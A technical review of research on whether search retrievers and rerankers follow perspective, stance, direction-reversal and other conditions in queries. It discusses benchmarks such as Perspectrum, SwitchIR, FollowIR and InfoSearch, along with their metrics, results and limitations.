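Zhao and colleagues searched Perspectrum with the root queries alone to see what retrievers return by default. The collection has equal numbers of supporting and opposing documents, but on average 58.5% of the relevant documents retrieved were supporting. The share was 55.6% for BM25 and 58.8% for SimCSE. On AllSides, where left, right and centre each make up a third of the collection, 44.3% of BM25's relevant results and 41.2% of SimCSE's came from right-wing media.

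The Perspectrum requests were not entirely neutral, though, because the root query is the claim itself, and a claim like "schools should allow military recruitment" takes a side. A document that agrees with a claim probably tends to repeat its wording and ideas, which would raise its score under both keyword matching and embeddings.

For *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) collected about 3,200 disputed questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, to use as queries instead of one-sided claims. They searched Wikipedia, a large snapshot of the web, and pages from Google, and used a small language model trained on GPT-4's labels to identify the viewpoints in each result. For every retriever, when the first five results covered only one side, it was significantly more often the supporting side. These collections aren't balanced,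 so some of the lean could come from what people publish. PIR rules out that explanation by using a balanced collection, but its root queries are one-sided, so the two studies are more convincing together than either is alone.

The missing side was usually available. In the web snapshot, the combined top 100 results of four retrievers covered every listed viewpoint for 89% of the questions, while the first five results of the best single retriever did so for about 40%.

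Chen and Choi then replaced each question with a statement that took a side. They measured the lean as

$$\Delta = \frac{s - o}{s}$$

where $s$ and $o$ are the percentages of results that contain the supporting and the opposing view. With 40% supporting and 30% opposing, $\Delta$ is 0.25. With the numbers swapped it is −0.33, so the scale is not symmetric and only the direction of a change is easy to interpret. On Wikipedia, a supporting statement raised $\Delta$ for every retriever and an opposing statement lowered it. The web collections showed the same pattern, except for DPR.

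This suggests an easy way to steer: search with the opinion one wants to find instead of asking for documents that express it. Searching with opinions can also broaden the results. When GPT-4 wrote several viewpoints on a question and the system searched with each in turn, coverage of all the viewpoints improved in six of eight combinations of retriever and collection. For BM25 on Wikipedia, the share of questions with full coverage rose from 8.2% to 10.4%.

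Newer retrievers still lean toward the side a query takes, but the effect can be small. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, had a language model write 3,723 pairs of search queries, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning query about the same aspect of the same news story. In one pair, the left-leaning query asked whether a higher minimum wage would fairly reduce inequality, and the right-leaning one asked whether it would unfairly cost jobs. The collection had equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles on each story.

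All six retrievers, including BM25, favoured the query's side. The lean of a result list is the share of right-leaning articles minus the share of left-leaning ones, and the average difference in lean between paired queries ranged from 0.023 to 0.045. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in a list of ten changes the lean by 0.2, so the smallest effect equals one such replacement in about every nine pairs of queries, and the largest equals one in every four or five. These queries only hinted at a side, so explicitly asking for articles from that side could well have a larger effect.

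### Removing the perspective's direction

Zhao and colleagues also tried to make SimCSE respond more strongly to the perspective without retraining it. Their method, *perspective-aware projection*, has three steps:

1. Turn the full request, the perspective phrase and every document into vectors $\mathbf{q}$, $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$.
2. Scale the perspective phrase's vector to length 1, which gives $\mathbf{u}$, and subtract from the request's vector the part that points in that direction:

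$$\mathbf{q}' = \mathbf{q} - (\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

3. Rank the documents by the cosine between $\mathbf{q}'$ and $\mathbf{c}$. A variant called PAP+ applies the same subtraction to the documents first.

In a two-dimensional example, the phrase "find a claim that opposes the argument" is at (1, 0) and the full request is at (0.8, 0.6). Document A, at (0.96, 0.28), resembles the phrase, and document B, at (0.28, 0.96), resembles the rest of the request. Before the projection, A ranks first, with a cosine similarity to the request of 0.94, compared with 0.80 for B. The projection removes the phrase's direction from the request, leaving (0, 0.6). B then ranks first, with a similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.28 for A.

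The paper describes projection as emphasising the perspective, but the formula removes the perspective phrase's own direction. This may help because a document shouldn't rank highly just for resembling the words "claim" and "argument". Information about the requested side could survive in other directions, since the vector of a full request is not the sum of its parts. This explanation is a guess, and it is less certain because the opposite approach also helped. Adding the perspective's vector to the root query's, which strengthens the direction that projection removes, raised the average p-Recall@5 from 44.3 to 45.8. Projection raised it to 46.0, and PAP+ to 46.4.

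Nearly all of PAP+'s average gain comes from AllSides, where the score rose from 10.8 to 23.1. The score rose from 52.1 to 55.2 on Perspectrum, fell from 11.0 to 7.3 on AGNews, and hardly changed on the other datasets.

The paper reports a 29.9% rise in how well essays matched their assigned viewpoint. GPT-3.5 wrote short essays for 30 examples from Perspectrum, each with a topic, a side to take and the first five documents from a retriever. A program scored how positive or negative each essay's language was, and the 29.9% figure is based on the correlation between these scores and the assigned sides.

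| Documents given to GPT-3.5 | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.161 |
| From SimCSE | −0.024 |
| From SimCSE with projection | 0.185 |
| From SimCSE with PAP+ | 0.209 |
| The correct documents | 0.387 |

The 29.9% appears to compare PAP+ with using no documents, because 0.209 is about 30% more than 0.161. Ordinary SimCSE is the more natural baseline for a change to SimCSE, and against it the correlation rose by 0.233. But with 30 essays, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level. The paper marks even 0.161 as significant, which would require roughly 150 essays, so either there were several essays per example or the test is wrong. Positive language is also a crude measure of support, since an essay in favour of protecting animals might be full of words like "cruelty" and "suffering".

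### What newer models change

*Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested requests for one kind of explanation, such as an economic rather than a military account of the fall of Rome. Of the textbook passages that BM25, a keyword retriever, returned, 43.5% belonged to the requested perspective and 32.2% to a competing one. For BGE, an embedding retriever, the figures were 47.4% and 36.5%. BGE found more relevant passages, but it was no better than BM25 at telling the perspectives apart. For both methods, the requested perspective made up about 57% of the passages that belonged to either group.

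*Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) contains the most informative recent test of retrieving supporting and opposing arguments. Each request combines a claim with an instruction such as "Find statements endorsing" or "Find statements rejecting". If a claim has four arguments on the requested side, the test scores only the first four results, so a perfect retriever would score 100%. This stricter cutoff avoids most of the problem with p-Recall@5, because a retriever that ignores the instruction fills many of the places with arguments from the wrong side and so scores lower.

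The table shows the results for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the strongest of three embedding models, on 71 claims that it had not seen in training.

| System | Correct | Right topic, wrong side | Wrong topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained for this task | 59.7% | 39.7% | 0.7% |
| Untrained, with reranker | 61.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| Trained on stance | 95.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Trained on stance, with reranker | 64.5% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

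Before training, the model almost always got the topic right but got the side wrong about 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Deleting the word for the requested side hardly changed the similarity scores. The deletion raised the similarity for arguments on the wrong side by an average of 0.035, compared with 0.238 after training.

Most surprisingly, Qwen3-Reranker-8B barely helped the untrained retriever and undid most of the gain from training. Reading the request and the document together is evidently not enough if a model has learned to judge topical relevance. However, this result comes from one reranker, and the experiment didn't include a general-purpose language model with a prompt that explains what counts as support, like the more detailed prompt in the Cuban experiment.

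Each training example had a request, an argument on the requested side of a claim and one on the opposite side, and the model learned to place the first argument closer to the request than the second. As a side effect, which Sparacino and colleagues call *topical collapse*, the model started to return arguments that took the requested side but were about a different claim. On a harder set of 1,746 real-world claims, arguments on the wrong side fell from 33.0% of results to 3.0%, but arguments about other claims rose from 14.0% to 32.0%, so the share of correct results rose only from 53.1% to 65.0%.

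Two changes to the training examples helped a little, together raising the correct share to 67.0%. The first added wrong answers about other claims. The second used a language model to rewrite arguments so that they kept most of their words but no longer supported the same side, which made it harder to tell the sides apart by style. BM25 matches keywords, so it can't distinguish the sides, but it does keep a search on topic. Mixing it in with a weight of 10% raised the correct share further, to 69.7%, but also raised the share of arguments on the wrong side from 4.2% to 5.8%.

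Newer retrievers also favor supporting documents, at least when they have not been trained on stance. On the 1,746 claims, the untrained Qwen model was correct 57.1% of the time for supporting requests and 49.7% for attacking ones, even though the collection has more attacking arguments than supporting ones. The pattern has exceptions, including a small medical collection on which the same model did better with attacking requests. On the 71 claims, the reranker widened the gap from 7.5 points to 16. Training on stance reduced it to about 3 points on those claims and to less than 2 on the larger set.

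## Reversing the direction of a request

The opposing arguments that Sparacino and colleagues used shared few words, with an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.09. Opposite agendas can overlap far more. "The shortages caused the protests" and "the protests caused the shortages" contain exactly the same words, but the first implies that whoever runs the economy is to blame, and the second that the protesters are. BM25 ignores word order, so it ranks the documents in any collection the same way for both.

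*When Direction Matters* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SwitchIR to test whether neural models do better. Each test group has a fixed query, two fixed documents, and a set of instructions that determine which document should come first. The model always receives both documents, so a failure can't come from a search that missed one of them.

### Three ways to swap the right answer

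| Category | Request | Opposite request | Controlled groups | Realistic groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint Shift | battery storage for teen users | battery storage for adult users | 50 | 20 |
| Explicit Filtering | include pricing, exclude safety warnings | include safety warnings, exclude pricing | 50 | 20 |
| Relational Flip | signal Aurora causes response Kestrel | response Kestrel causes signal Aurora | 600 | 100 |

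Constraint Shift is the easy control because the word "teen" occurs in only one of the two documents. In Explicit Filtering, both documents mention pricing and safety warnings, and a model has to work out which of these topics the user wants left out. This is easier with the controlled documents than it would be in practice, because they state what they omit ("explicitly excludes safety warnings"), which real articles seldom do.

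Relational Flip reverses a relation between the same two things. Besides cause and effect, it covers which event came first, which quantity is larger, which thing contains the other, who acted on whom, and who gave something to whom.

The 700 controlled groups come from templates, which keep the wording as constant as possible. For the 140 realistic groups, a language model helped rewrite the queries and documents as more natural text, and Wu and Zhang checked every group by hand. In one realistic group, a retailer's review of its holiday season attributes either the refund requests to late courier handoffs or the late handoffs to the refund requests.

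### Getting every version right

Each direction in Relational Flip has two wordings with the same meaning, so each group has four requests. Under the strictest metric, *ContrastAll*, a group is correct only if the model ranks the right document first for all four. Random ranking would get 1 group in 16 right (0.0625). Explicit Filtering has the same structure, with the "include" part first in one wording and the "exclude" part first in the other. Constraint Shift has only one wording per side, so random ranking would get a quarter of its groups right.

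| System | Controlled: Constraint Shift | Controlled: Explicit Filtering | Controlled: Relational Flip | Realistic: Constraint Shift | Realistic: Explicit Filtering | Realistic: Relational Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| BM25 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Seven neural retrievers, average | 0.986 | 0.923 | 0.015 | 0.943 | 0.679 | 0.084 |
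| Qwen3-Reranker-4B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.292 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.470 |

The seven retrievers are six embedding models and one model that compares texts word by word, using a separate vector for each word. They nearly always follow a visible attribute and nearly always fail a reversal. On the controlled reversals, they score lower on ContrastAll than random guessing would. A model that always prefers the same document would get one direction right and the other wrong in every group, so it would score 50% on single decisions and zero on ContrastAll. The seven retrievers were close to this, with 54% of single decisions right.

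Requiring success with a second wording also lowered the pass rate a lot. With the first wording alone, the retrievers got both directions right in 21% of the controlled groups on average. If the second wording were equally hard and the results were independent, about 5% of groups would pass with both, but only 1.5% did. The retrievers seem to have tended to pass with one wording and fail with the other. Word order is a possible cause. If one wording is "signal Aurora causes response Kestrel" and the other is something like "response Kestrel results from signal Aurora", the second has the names in the same order as the request for the opposite direction.

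A model can do well on other instruction tests and still fail at reversals. Promptriever has the best score of the six embedding models on p-MRR, an established measure of how rankings respond to instructions, but it passed none of the controlled reversals. It had a perfect score on Explicit Filtering in both sets. Other retrievers scored between 0.15 and 0.90 on the realistic filtering groups, though with 20 groups, each one changes the score by 0.05.

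The reranker is clearly better at reversals, but it still failed more than half of the realistic groups. It did better on those than on the controlled groups, perhaps because the realistic passages can be more explicit. For example, the two passages about the retailer each name one cause and then reject the reverse explanation. Invented names like "signal Aurora" may also be harder to handle than couriers and refunds.

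### Why keyword matching scores exactly zero

BM25 gets every controlled Constraint Shift group right because "teen" matches one document and "adult" matches the other. In the other two controlled categories, the two documents contain the same words, so BM25 gives them equal scores. SwitchIR counts ties as errors, so BM25 gets 0% of single decisions right in those categories, while random guessing would get about half right.

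The tie rule makes keyword matching look worse on single decisions but does not change the joint score. A search engine that broke ties by document number would rank the same document first for both directions, so its score on single decisions would rise to 50% while its ContrastAll stayed at zero.

The zero on realistic Constraint Shift is harder to explain, because the two documents in this category differ in content. BM25 did not get any individual decision right here either, and if it had always preferred the same document, it would have gotten half of them right. The passages therefore probably tied again, which could happen if both were equally long and neither used the request's word for the attribute. With only 20 groups, this is weak evidence about how keyword matching handles attributes in ordinary text.

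### When a ranking reverses

Wu and Zhang derive an exact condition for getting both directions right. Let $D_1$ be the document in which A causes B, and $D_2$ the one in which B causes A. For each request, take the score of $D_1$ minus the score of $D_2$, and call this gap $g_{AB}$ when the user asks for "A causes B" and $g_{BA}$ when the user asks for the reverse. Now define

$$b = \frac{g_{AB} + g_{BA}}{2}, \qquad r = \frac{g_{AB} - g_{BA}}{2}$$

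Here $b$ is the model's fixed preference for $D_1$, averaged over the two requests, and $r$ is its response to the change of request. It follows that $g_{AB} = b + r$ and $g_{BA} = b - r$. The first request needs $D_1$ on top, so $b + r$ must be positive. The second needs $D_2$ on top, so $b - r$ must be negative. Both hold only if

$$r > |b|$$

Suppose the preference is 0.05 and the response is 0.03. The model might score $D_1$ at 0.80 and $D_2$ at 0.72 for the first request, and 0.77 and 0.75 for the second. The gap shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02, so the scores move in the right direction, but $D_1$ is still first and the user sees the same ranking. With a response of 0.06, the gaps would have been 0.11 and −0.01, and $D_2$ would have ranked first for the second request.

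For embedding retrievers one can say more about where $r$ comes from. If $\Delta_x$ is the difference between the two request vectors, $\Delta_y$ the difference between the two document vectors (all scaled to length 1), and $\theta$ the angle between these differences, then

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta_x\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_y\rVert\cos\theta$$

Near-identical wording therefore reduces $r$ in two ways, through the requests and through the documents. If the two requests have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and so do the two documents, both differences have length 0.2, and $r$ can be at most $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. The fixed preference depends on the document difference but doesn't shrink when the requests become more alike, and in this example it could be almost 0.2. It will usually be well below that limit, but any value above 0.02 is enough to outweigh $r$.

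Wu and Zhang measured both quantities for four of the embedding models. In every model and both datasets, the average size of the preference exceeded the average response. The response was large enough to overcome the preference in 14 to 26% of controlled cases and 14 to 33% of realistic ones. They conclude that the main failure is a response in the right direction that is too weak. This fits the realistic data, where such responses made up 46 to 59% of cases. It fits the controlled data less well, since they made up 29 to 37% of cases there, and for every model the response was zero or went the wrong way in at least 37%.

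A fixed preference can come from features unrelated to the request's direction. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found that embedding retrievers favour short documents, documents with the matching sentence near the start, repeated names and exact spellings. When a made-up document combined several of these features but lacked the answer, the retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. Those retrievers are now old, and SwitchIR's templates probably hold most such features constant. Real articles from opposing sides differ in length and style, so the fixed preference could be larger for them. They also differ more in content, so the response to the request's direction could be larger too.

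### Training a model to notice direction

Fine-tuning can reduce this weakness in embedding models. Wu and Zhang fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding to score the correct document above the reversed one. After training on 70 groups from one type of relation, the 4-billion-parameter model passed 99.0% of new controlled groups of that type but only 28.1% of groups of other types.

More varied training data helped a great deal. In a second experiment, the models were trained on 350 groups from five types of relation and tested on the unseen sixth type.

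| Model | Controlled, before | Controlled, after | Realistic, before | Realistic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.0% | 35.7% | 2.0% | 13.5% |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.0% | 92.5% | 9.9% | 70.1% |

The realistic figures matter more, because the controlled groups share a template style across relations, which a model could learn. The 70.1% also combines very different results across relations. The larger model passed 97.5% of the unseen groups about who acted on whom, 64.7% of those about causes and 17.6% of those about what contains what.

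This training is likely to cause the topical collapse that Sparacino and colleagues found, but SwitchIR can't detect it because both of its documents are always on the right topic. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reported a related problem in models trained to handle negation. One embedding model reached 50.1% on negation but scored 0.06 on a standard search test, where 1 is perfect. Stopping the training at a point that balanced the two tests gave 48.9% and 0.20, so most of that damage was avoidable.

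Reversed requests can also be used to train retrievers to follow instructions in general. In *Dual-View Training for Instruction-Following Information Retrieval*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a document that satisfied an instruction and one that violated it, and had a language model write a new instruction that the second satisfied and the first violated. Replacing half of the training examples with these swapped versions made a small retriever 45% more sensitive to instructions, as measured by p-MRR. Its general ranking score fell from 21.3 to 19.7, perhaps because it was trained on fewer different documents. A larger training set built the same way produced a score of 21.4 and a larger gain in sensitivity.

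### From reversed relations to viewpoints

A retriever that fails on the causal and temporal relations in SwitchIR won't necessarily fail on every pair of opposite political agendas. Some disputes do depend on the direction of a relation, such as who fired first or whether a policy caused a recession or responded to one. Many others are about values or which facts deserve attention, and in those the documents on each side use different words, which makes them easier for a model to tell apart.

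Research on political queries shows a similar gap between what a model represents and how it ranks. Tang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell left-leaning from right-leaning queries using only the retrievers' query vectors. It reached an F1 score of about 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The vectors therefore encoded the query's political side, yet switching sides barely changed the mix of articles in the results. In SwitchIR's terms, a difference between two request vectors produces a strong response only if it lines up with the difference between the documents.

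SwitchIR also did not focus on large general-purpose models prompted to rank, like the one that steered the Cuban storylines. Its strongest system is a 4-billion-parameter reranker built to judge relevance. The nearest evidence on prompted models comes from NevIR, a benchmark of passage pairs that differ in a negation, with one query for each passage. To pass a pair, a model must rank the passages correctly for both queries, which random guessing does 25% of the time. Van den Elsen and colleagues found that TF-IDF passed 2.0% of pairs, the embedding model GritLM 39.0%, GPT-4o 70.1% and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, 77.3%. On the comparable measure, with one wording per direction, GritLM passed 24.5% of SwitchIR's controlled reversals, so reversals may be harder than negation. However, GPT-4o and o3-mini are far behind current models. Today's best models would probably do better on reversals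 than the embedding retrievers, but SwitchIR has no results for them.

The prompting method also matters. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B grade NevIR passages one at a time from 0 to 4, and broke ties with a combined keyword and embedding search. This ranked the passages correctly in both directions for 59.0% of pairs, compared with 10.8% for the combined search alone. But when the model graded only the two passages, without a tie-breaker, it gave them equal grades in 28.4% of comparisons. A reranker that outputs a continuous score tied in only two of the 2,736 comparisons, so whole-number grades are a poor choice for distinguishing documents that differ in one respect.

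Bian and colleagues also show that a ranker can improve on a two-document test while placing the right passage much lower in the full list. They trained a ranker only on which passage of each pair should come first, then had it order the full list of search results. It put the right passage above its counterpart 56.6% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the combined search, but the right passage's average position fell from 4th to 92nd.

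## Adding conditions to searches of scientific papers and web pages

Each group in SwitchIR contains only two documents, so the benchmark can't measure how far an instruction moves a document in a longer list. The usual measure is p-MRR, which Weller and colleagues introduced with FollowIR. Tests that use p-MRR typically add a condition to a topic, such as "papers with a similar method" or "pages written for beginners". An agenda is also such a condition, but judging whether an article advances a viewpoint is harder than judging whether it is in Spanish.

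### Measuring how far a document moves

FollowIR reuses the instructions that professional assessors followed when they labelled news articles for TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Two experts made each instruction stricter, so that roughly half of the previously relevant documents no longer qualified. A stricter instruction can't make new documents relevant, so the experts only had to relabel those that were already relevant. *mFollowIR* (Weller, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does the same for searches in Chinese, Persian and Russian. One of its original instructions covers articles about health risks from any use of Teflon, and the stricter version covers only uses related to chemicals.

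p-MRR compares the ranks of one document under two instructions, only one of which it satisfies. If $R_{\text{own}}$ is its rank under the instruction it satisfies and $R_{\text{other}}$ its rank under the other, then

$$p\text{-MRR} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{R_{\text{own}}}{R_{\text{other}}} & \text{if } R_{\text{own}} \le R_{\text{other}} \\[2ex] \dfrac{R_{\text{other}}}{R_{\text{own}}} - 1 & \text{if } R_{\text{own}} > R_{\text{other}} \end{cases}$$

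A document ranked 2nd under its own instruction and 8th under the other scores $1 - 2/8 = 0.75$. With the ranks swapped, it scores −0.75, and a document whose rank doesn't change scores 0. The final score is the average over each query's documents, then over all queries, usually multiplied by 100.

The score depends only on the ratio of the two ranks. A drop from 1st to 2nd place scores 0.5 and a drop from 99th to 100th only 0.01, as Weller and colleagues intended. But a drop from 20th to 80th scores 0.75, even though a user who reads only the first ten results would never notice it.

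The FollowIR version is also limited because it tracks only the documents that should fall. If the stricter instruction causes a model to move every relevant document from the top ten to around 50th place, its p-MRR will be high, even though the documents that still qualify have fallen too. Weller and colleagues report ordinary relevance scores next to p-MRR, but only for the original instructions, so these scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

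A model can also score well on relevance and badly on p-MRR. Most documents that satisfy an instruction share its topic and many of its words, so a model can find them without using the conditions. In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's largest embedding model tied for the best relevance score (25.3) but had a p-MRR of −2.7. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general language model with no training for search, scored 23.4 on relevance and +10.1 on p-MRR. p-MRR also does not predict success on reversed relations, since Wu and Zhang found more consistent reversals in two models with p-MRR near zero than in the model with the highest p-MRR.

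### Finding papers by background, method or result

A researcher who has one useful paper may want others on the same problem, or others that apply the same method to a different problem. *Can Instructed Retrieval Models Really Support Exploration?* (Maheshwari, Mysore and Zamani, 2026) tested such requests on about 800,000 computer science and engineering papers. Each of the 50 queries combines a paper's abstract with one aspect (background, method or result). For each query, at least two experts had labelled an average of 200 papers by how similar they were to the query paper in that aspect.

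SciNCL is an embedding model for scientific papers that doesn't use instructions. It supplied the first 200 results, and the other models reordered them. GPT-4o and the Llama and Mistral models compared papers two at a time. NDCG@20 measures how close the first 20 results are to the best possible order. Higher places count for more, and a perfect score is 100.

| Ranker | Relevance (NDCG@20) | Response to the instruction (p-MRR) |
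|---|---|---|
| Experts | 77.9 | +25.3 |
| GritLM-7B | 42.4 | +2.02 |
| GPT-4o | 41.1 | +0.97 |
| SciNCL | 36.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 34.8 | +4.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | −1.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24.4 | −4.00 |

The experts' own labels give a p-MRR of 25.3, which is a more realistic target than 100. A ranker would score about that if every paper were 15th under its own instruction and 20th under the other. GritLM's score of 2.02 corresponds roughly to a move from 50th place to 49th.

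GritLM and GPT-4o ranked papers best but hardly responded to the aspect named in the instruction. For results, GPT-4o's response had the wrong sign (−2.39), meaning that papers with similar results tended to rank higher when the instruction asked for a different aspect. Llama-3-70B responded most among the models in the table, but its rankings were less relevant than those of SciNCL, which can't respond to the instruction at all.

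Each model's p-MRR is less certain than its relevance score. p-MRR needs two instructions for the same abstract, and only 32 of the 50 queries share their abstract with another query, so it probably depends on 16 papers. Maheshwari and colleagues tested the relevance scores for statistical significance but don't report a test for p-MRR. The order of Llama, GritLM and GPT-4o could therefore be due to chance, though the gap between all three and the experts is much larger. All of these models are well behind current ones.

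Every model except Llama-3-8B was better at finding papers with a similar background than papers with a similar method. GritLM, for example, scored 53.2 on background and 28.8 on method. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that background is close to ordinary topical similarity, whereas two papers can use the same method and share few words. Viewpoints may be more like methods, because an article can support a claim without using any of its words.

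The rewording tests used GritLM alone:

| Input to GritLM-7B | Relevance | p-MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction naming the aspect | 42.4 | +2.02 |
| Generic instruction, no aspect | 42.1 | +0.18 |
| Long definition of the aspect | 41.4 | +2.01 |
| Three paraphrases, averaged | 42.0 | +1.53 |
| Only the abstract's sentences about the aspect | 38.2 | +5.89 |

GritLM beat SciNCL by about 6 points with an instruction that named the aspect, and by almost as much with one that didn't. Nearly all of its advantage therefore comes from being a better search model, not from following the instruction. A user who looked only at the relevance scores could easily attribute most of the advantage to the instruction.

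Changing the wording of the instruction made little difference, and a long definition did no better than a short phrase. In the Cuban storylines, a prompt that defined a fitting article and asked for reasoning raised alignment by a point, but GritLM is an embedding retriever here and doesn't reason about its input. Cutting the abstract down to the sentences about the requested aspect raised p-MRR the most.

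One likely reason is that the full abstract is the same in every request and much longer than the instruction, so it largely determines the request's vector. If so, changing the query steers an embedding retriever more than adding an instruction does, which also fits Chen and Choi's finding that a search expressing an opinion returns more documents that share it. Relevance fell by 4 points, probably because the shortened abstract lacks context.

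### One question for each condition

Conditions on web searches can be easier to check. InfoSearch, a benchmark from 2025, has 600 basic queries over 6,392 documents and six kinds of condition: audience, keyword, format, language, length and source. Each query has a version without a condition, versions with one, and versions with the opposite condition. For example, one version might be limited to pages for experts and its opposite to pages for a general audience.

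Ahmed and Al Musaddiq split the request before ranking anything. A language model separates it into a topic and a list of conditions, and a second call removes any condition that the user didn't state. This check can only delete conditions, because a wrongly added one could push the only good document out of the results, while a missed one leaves an ordinary ranking by topic. A judge model with 9 billion parameters then answers a narrow question about each part of the request for each document, and gives a probability for every possible answer. The document's score is the product of these probabilities:

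$$\text{score}(d) = U(d)\cdot\prod_{r} K_r(d)\cdot\prod_{a} A_a(d)\cdot T(d)$$

$U(d)$ is the probability that document $d$ is useful for the topic. $K_r(d)$ is the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question $r$, such as whether the document mentions a certain product, is the one the user wants. For an attribute $a$ with several options, $A_a(d)$ is the total probability of the options the user hasn't ruled out, such as every type of source except forums. The factor $T(d)$ handles dates and versions, and equals 1 for most requests.

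Suppose a user wants to know how photosynthesis works, from a page that is for a general audience and isn't a forum post. The probabilities here are made up:

| Document | Useful for topic | General audience | Not a forum post | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist review | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| School web page | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The review matches the topic better but fails one condition, so multiplying the scores ranks it well below the school page, while averaging them would rank it first. When scores are multiplied, failing any one condition can push a document far down the ranking, however relevant it is.

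Asking separate questions seems to matter more than multiplying the answers. When Ahmed and Al Musaddiq replaced the product with an average, their main score fell only from 50.9 to 47.4. They tried this after seeing the test results, so it is a rough check.

### Results on web pages

The main score, WISE (Weighted Instruction Sensitivity Evaluation), is higher when documents that satisfy a condition move up after the user adds that condition and move down after the user asks for the opposite. Changes near the top of the ranking count more. A score below zero means the ranking moved the wrong way. All the systems in this table reordered the same 100 documents per query.

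| Condition | GPT-4o, listwise | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 7.4 | 52.1 |
| Format | 21.9 | 45.3 |
| Length | 10.2 | 37.9 |
| Source | 45.2 | 65.2 |
| Keyword | 63.0 | 58.3 |
| Language | 53.1 | 46.7 |
| Average | 33.5 | 50.9 |

RankZephyr, the best open reranker among the published baselines, averaged 14.5. Asking separate questions worked best for conditions about the kind of document the user wants, which had little effect when GPT-4o ranked a whole list. Ranking the whole list with GPT-4o worked better for conditions that a model can check directly in the text.

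BM25 scored −42.1 on keyword conditions when it searched the whole collection. It probably searched for the words that users wanted to leave out.

Following the conditions didn't make the rankings less relevant. On requests without a condition, separate questions scored 82.9 on NDCG@10 and GPT-4o scored 83.8. On requests with a condition, separate questions scored 78.3 and GPT-4o scored 74.2.

The comparison with GPT-4o mixes two differences, because both the judge model and the way of asking changed. Ahmed and Al Musaddiq therefore gave their own judge a single combined question, which was whether the document is useful for the query including its instruction. They tested this on 300 queries, 50 for each kind of condition:

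| Measure | One combined question | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| WISE | 32.9 | 47.6 |
| p-MRR | 20.0 | 53.0 |
| SICR, from raw scores | 37.0 | 20.3 |
| SICR, from ranks | 52.0 | 67.0 |

The average gain of 14.7 points in WISE has a 95% confidence interval of 7.3 to 22.2, so it is unlikely to be noise. About four fifths of it comes from audience, which gained 46.9 points, and format, which gained 25.6. For source, the combined question was ahead by 10.5 points, but with only 50 queries that could be chance.

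Besides splitting the request, the separate version rates relevance on four levels instead of yes or no. Its rankings scored 3.7 points higher even on requests with no conditions to split, so that part of the improvement must come from the finer scale or the cleaned-up topic.

### Why SICR depends on how a system scores documents

The Strict Instruction Compliance Ratio (SICR) counts a query as a success only if the document that satisfies the condition does better when the user adds the condition and worse when the user asks for the opposite. On the full benchmark, GPT-4o scored 32.1 and separate questions scored 19.2, although separate questions scored higher than GPT-4o on WISE.

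The official code for SICR requires the document's raw score to rise, which almost never happens when the score is a product of probabilities. Without the conditions, the school page in the example scores 0.60 and ranks second to the review. With them, its score falls to 0.25, but it ranks first because the review's score falls much further. The user gets the requested change, yet SICR counts it as a failure. This happened often with language conditions, where 159 of 200 queries had an SICR of zero.

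When Ahmed and Al Musaddiq calculated SICR from ranks instead, their score rose from 19.2 to 67.0. Ranks are the better basis for judging controllability, because users see the order of the results, not the scores. However, we can't conclude that 67.0 beats GPT-4o's 32.1, because a listwise model outputs an order without scores, and the InfoSearch paper doesn't report how that order was converted into scores for SICR. The two numbers are comparable if the conversion used ranks.

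### Limits of the web-page results

Ahmed and Al Musaddiq wrote their list of document attributes with InfoSearch's six conditions in mind. For example, its language options are English, Chinese and "other". They haven't measured how well the method works with a list written for a different purpose. They also tried the system on 120 of the test queries during development, but leaving those out barely changes the results.

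GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its scores come from the InfoSearch paper, not a new run. A 9-billion-parameter judge given the combined question scored 32.9 on the smaller set of queries, close to GPT-4o's average of 33.5 on the full set. Today's best models would probably order a list with conditions much better than GPT-4o, so the 17-point lead could shrink or disappear. Comparing the combined and split requests on the same judge gives better evidence that splitting helps, at least for small models.

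Asking separate questions takes far more calls than listwise ranking, on average 145 per ranking compared with nine. But the calls are small, so the whole benchmark cost about $10, while Ahmed and Al Musaddiq estimate that GPT-4o would have cost $486. Most of the calls came from requests for the latest information, for which the system compared the dates of every pair of the 100 documents in both orders, which takes 9,900 calls. These comparisons slightly lowered the scores, even though the system had interpreted the requests correctly, because InfoSearch labels those documents by source and not by date.

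### Whether a viewpoint could be one more condition

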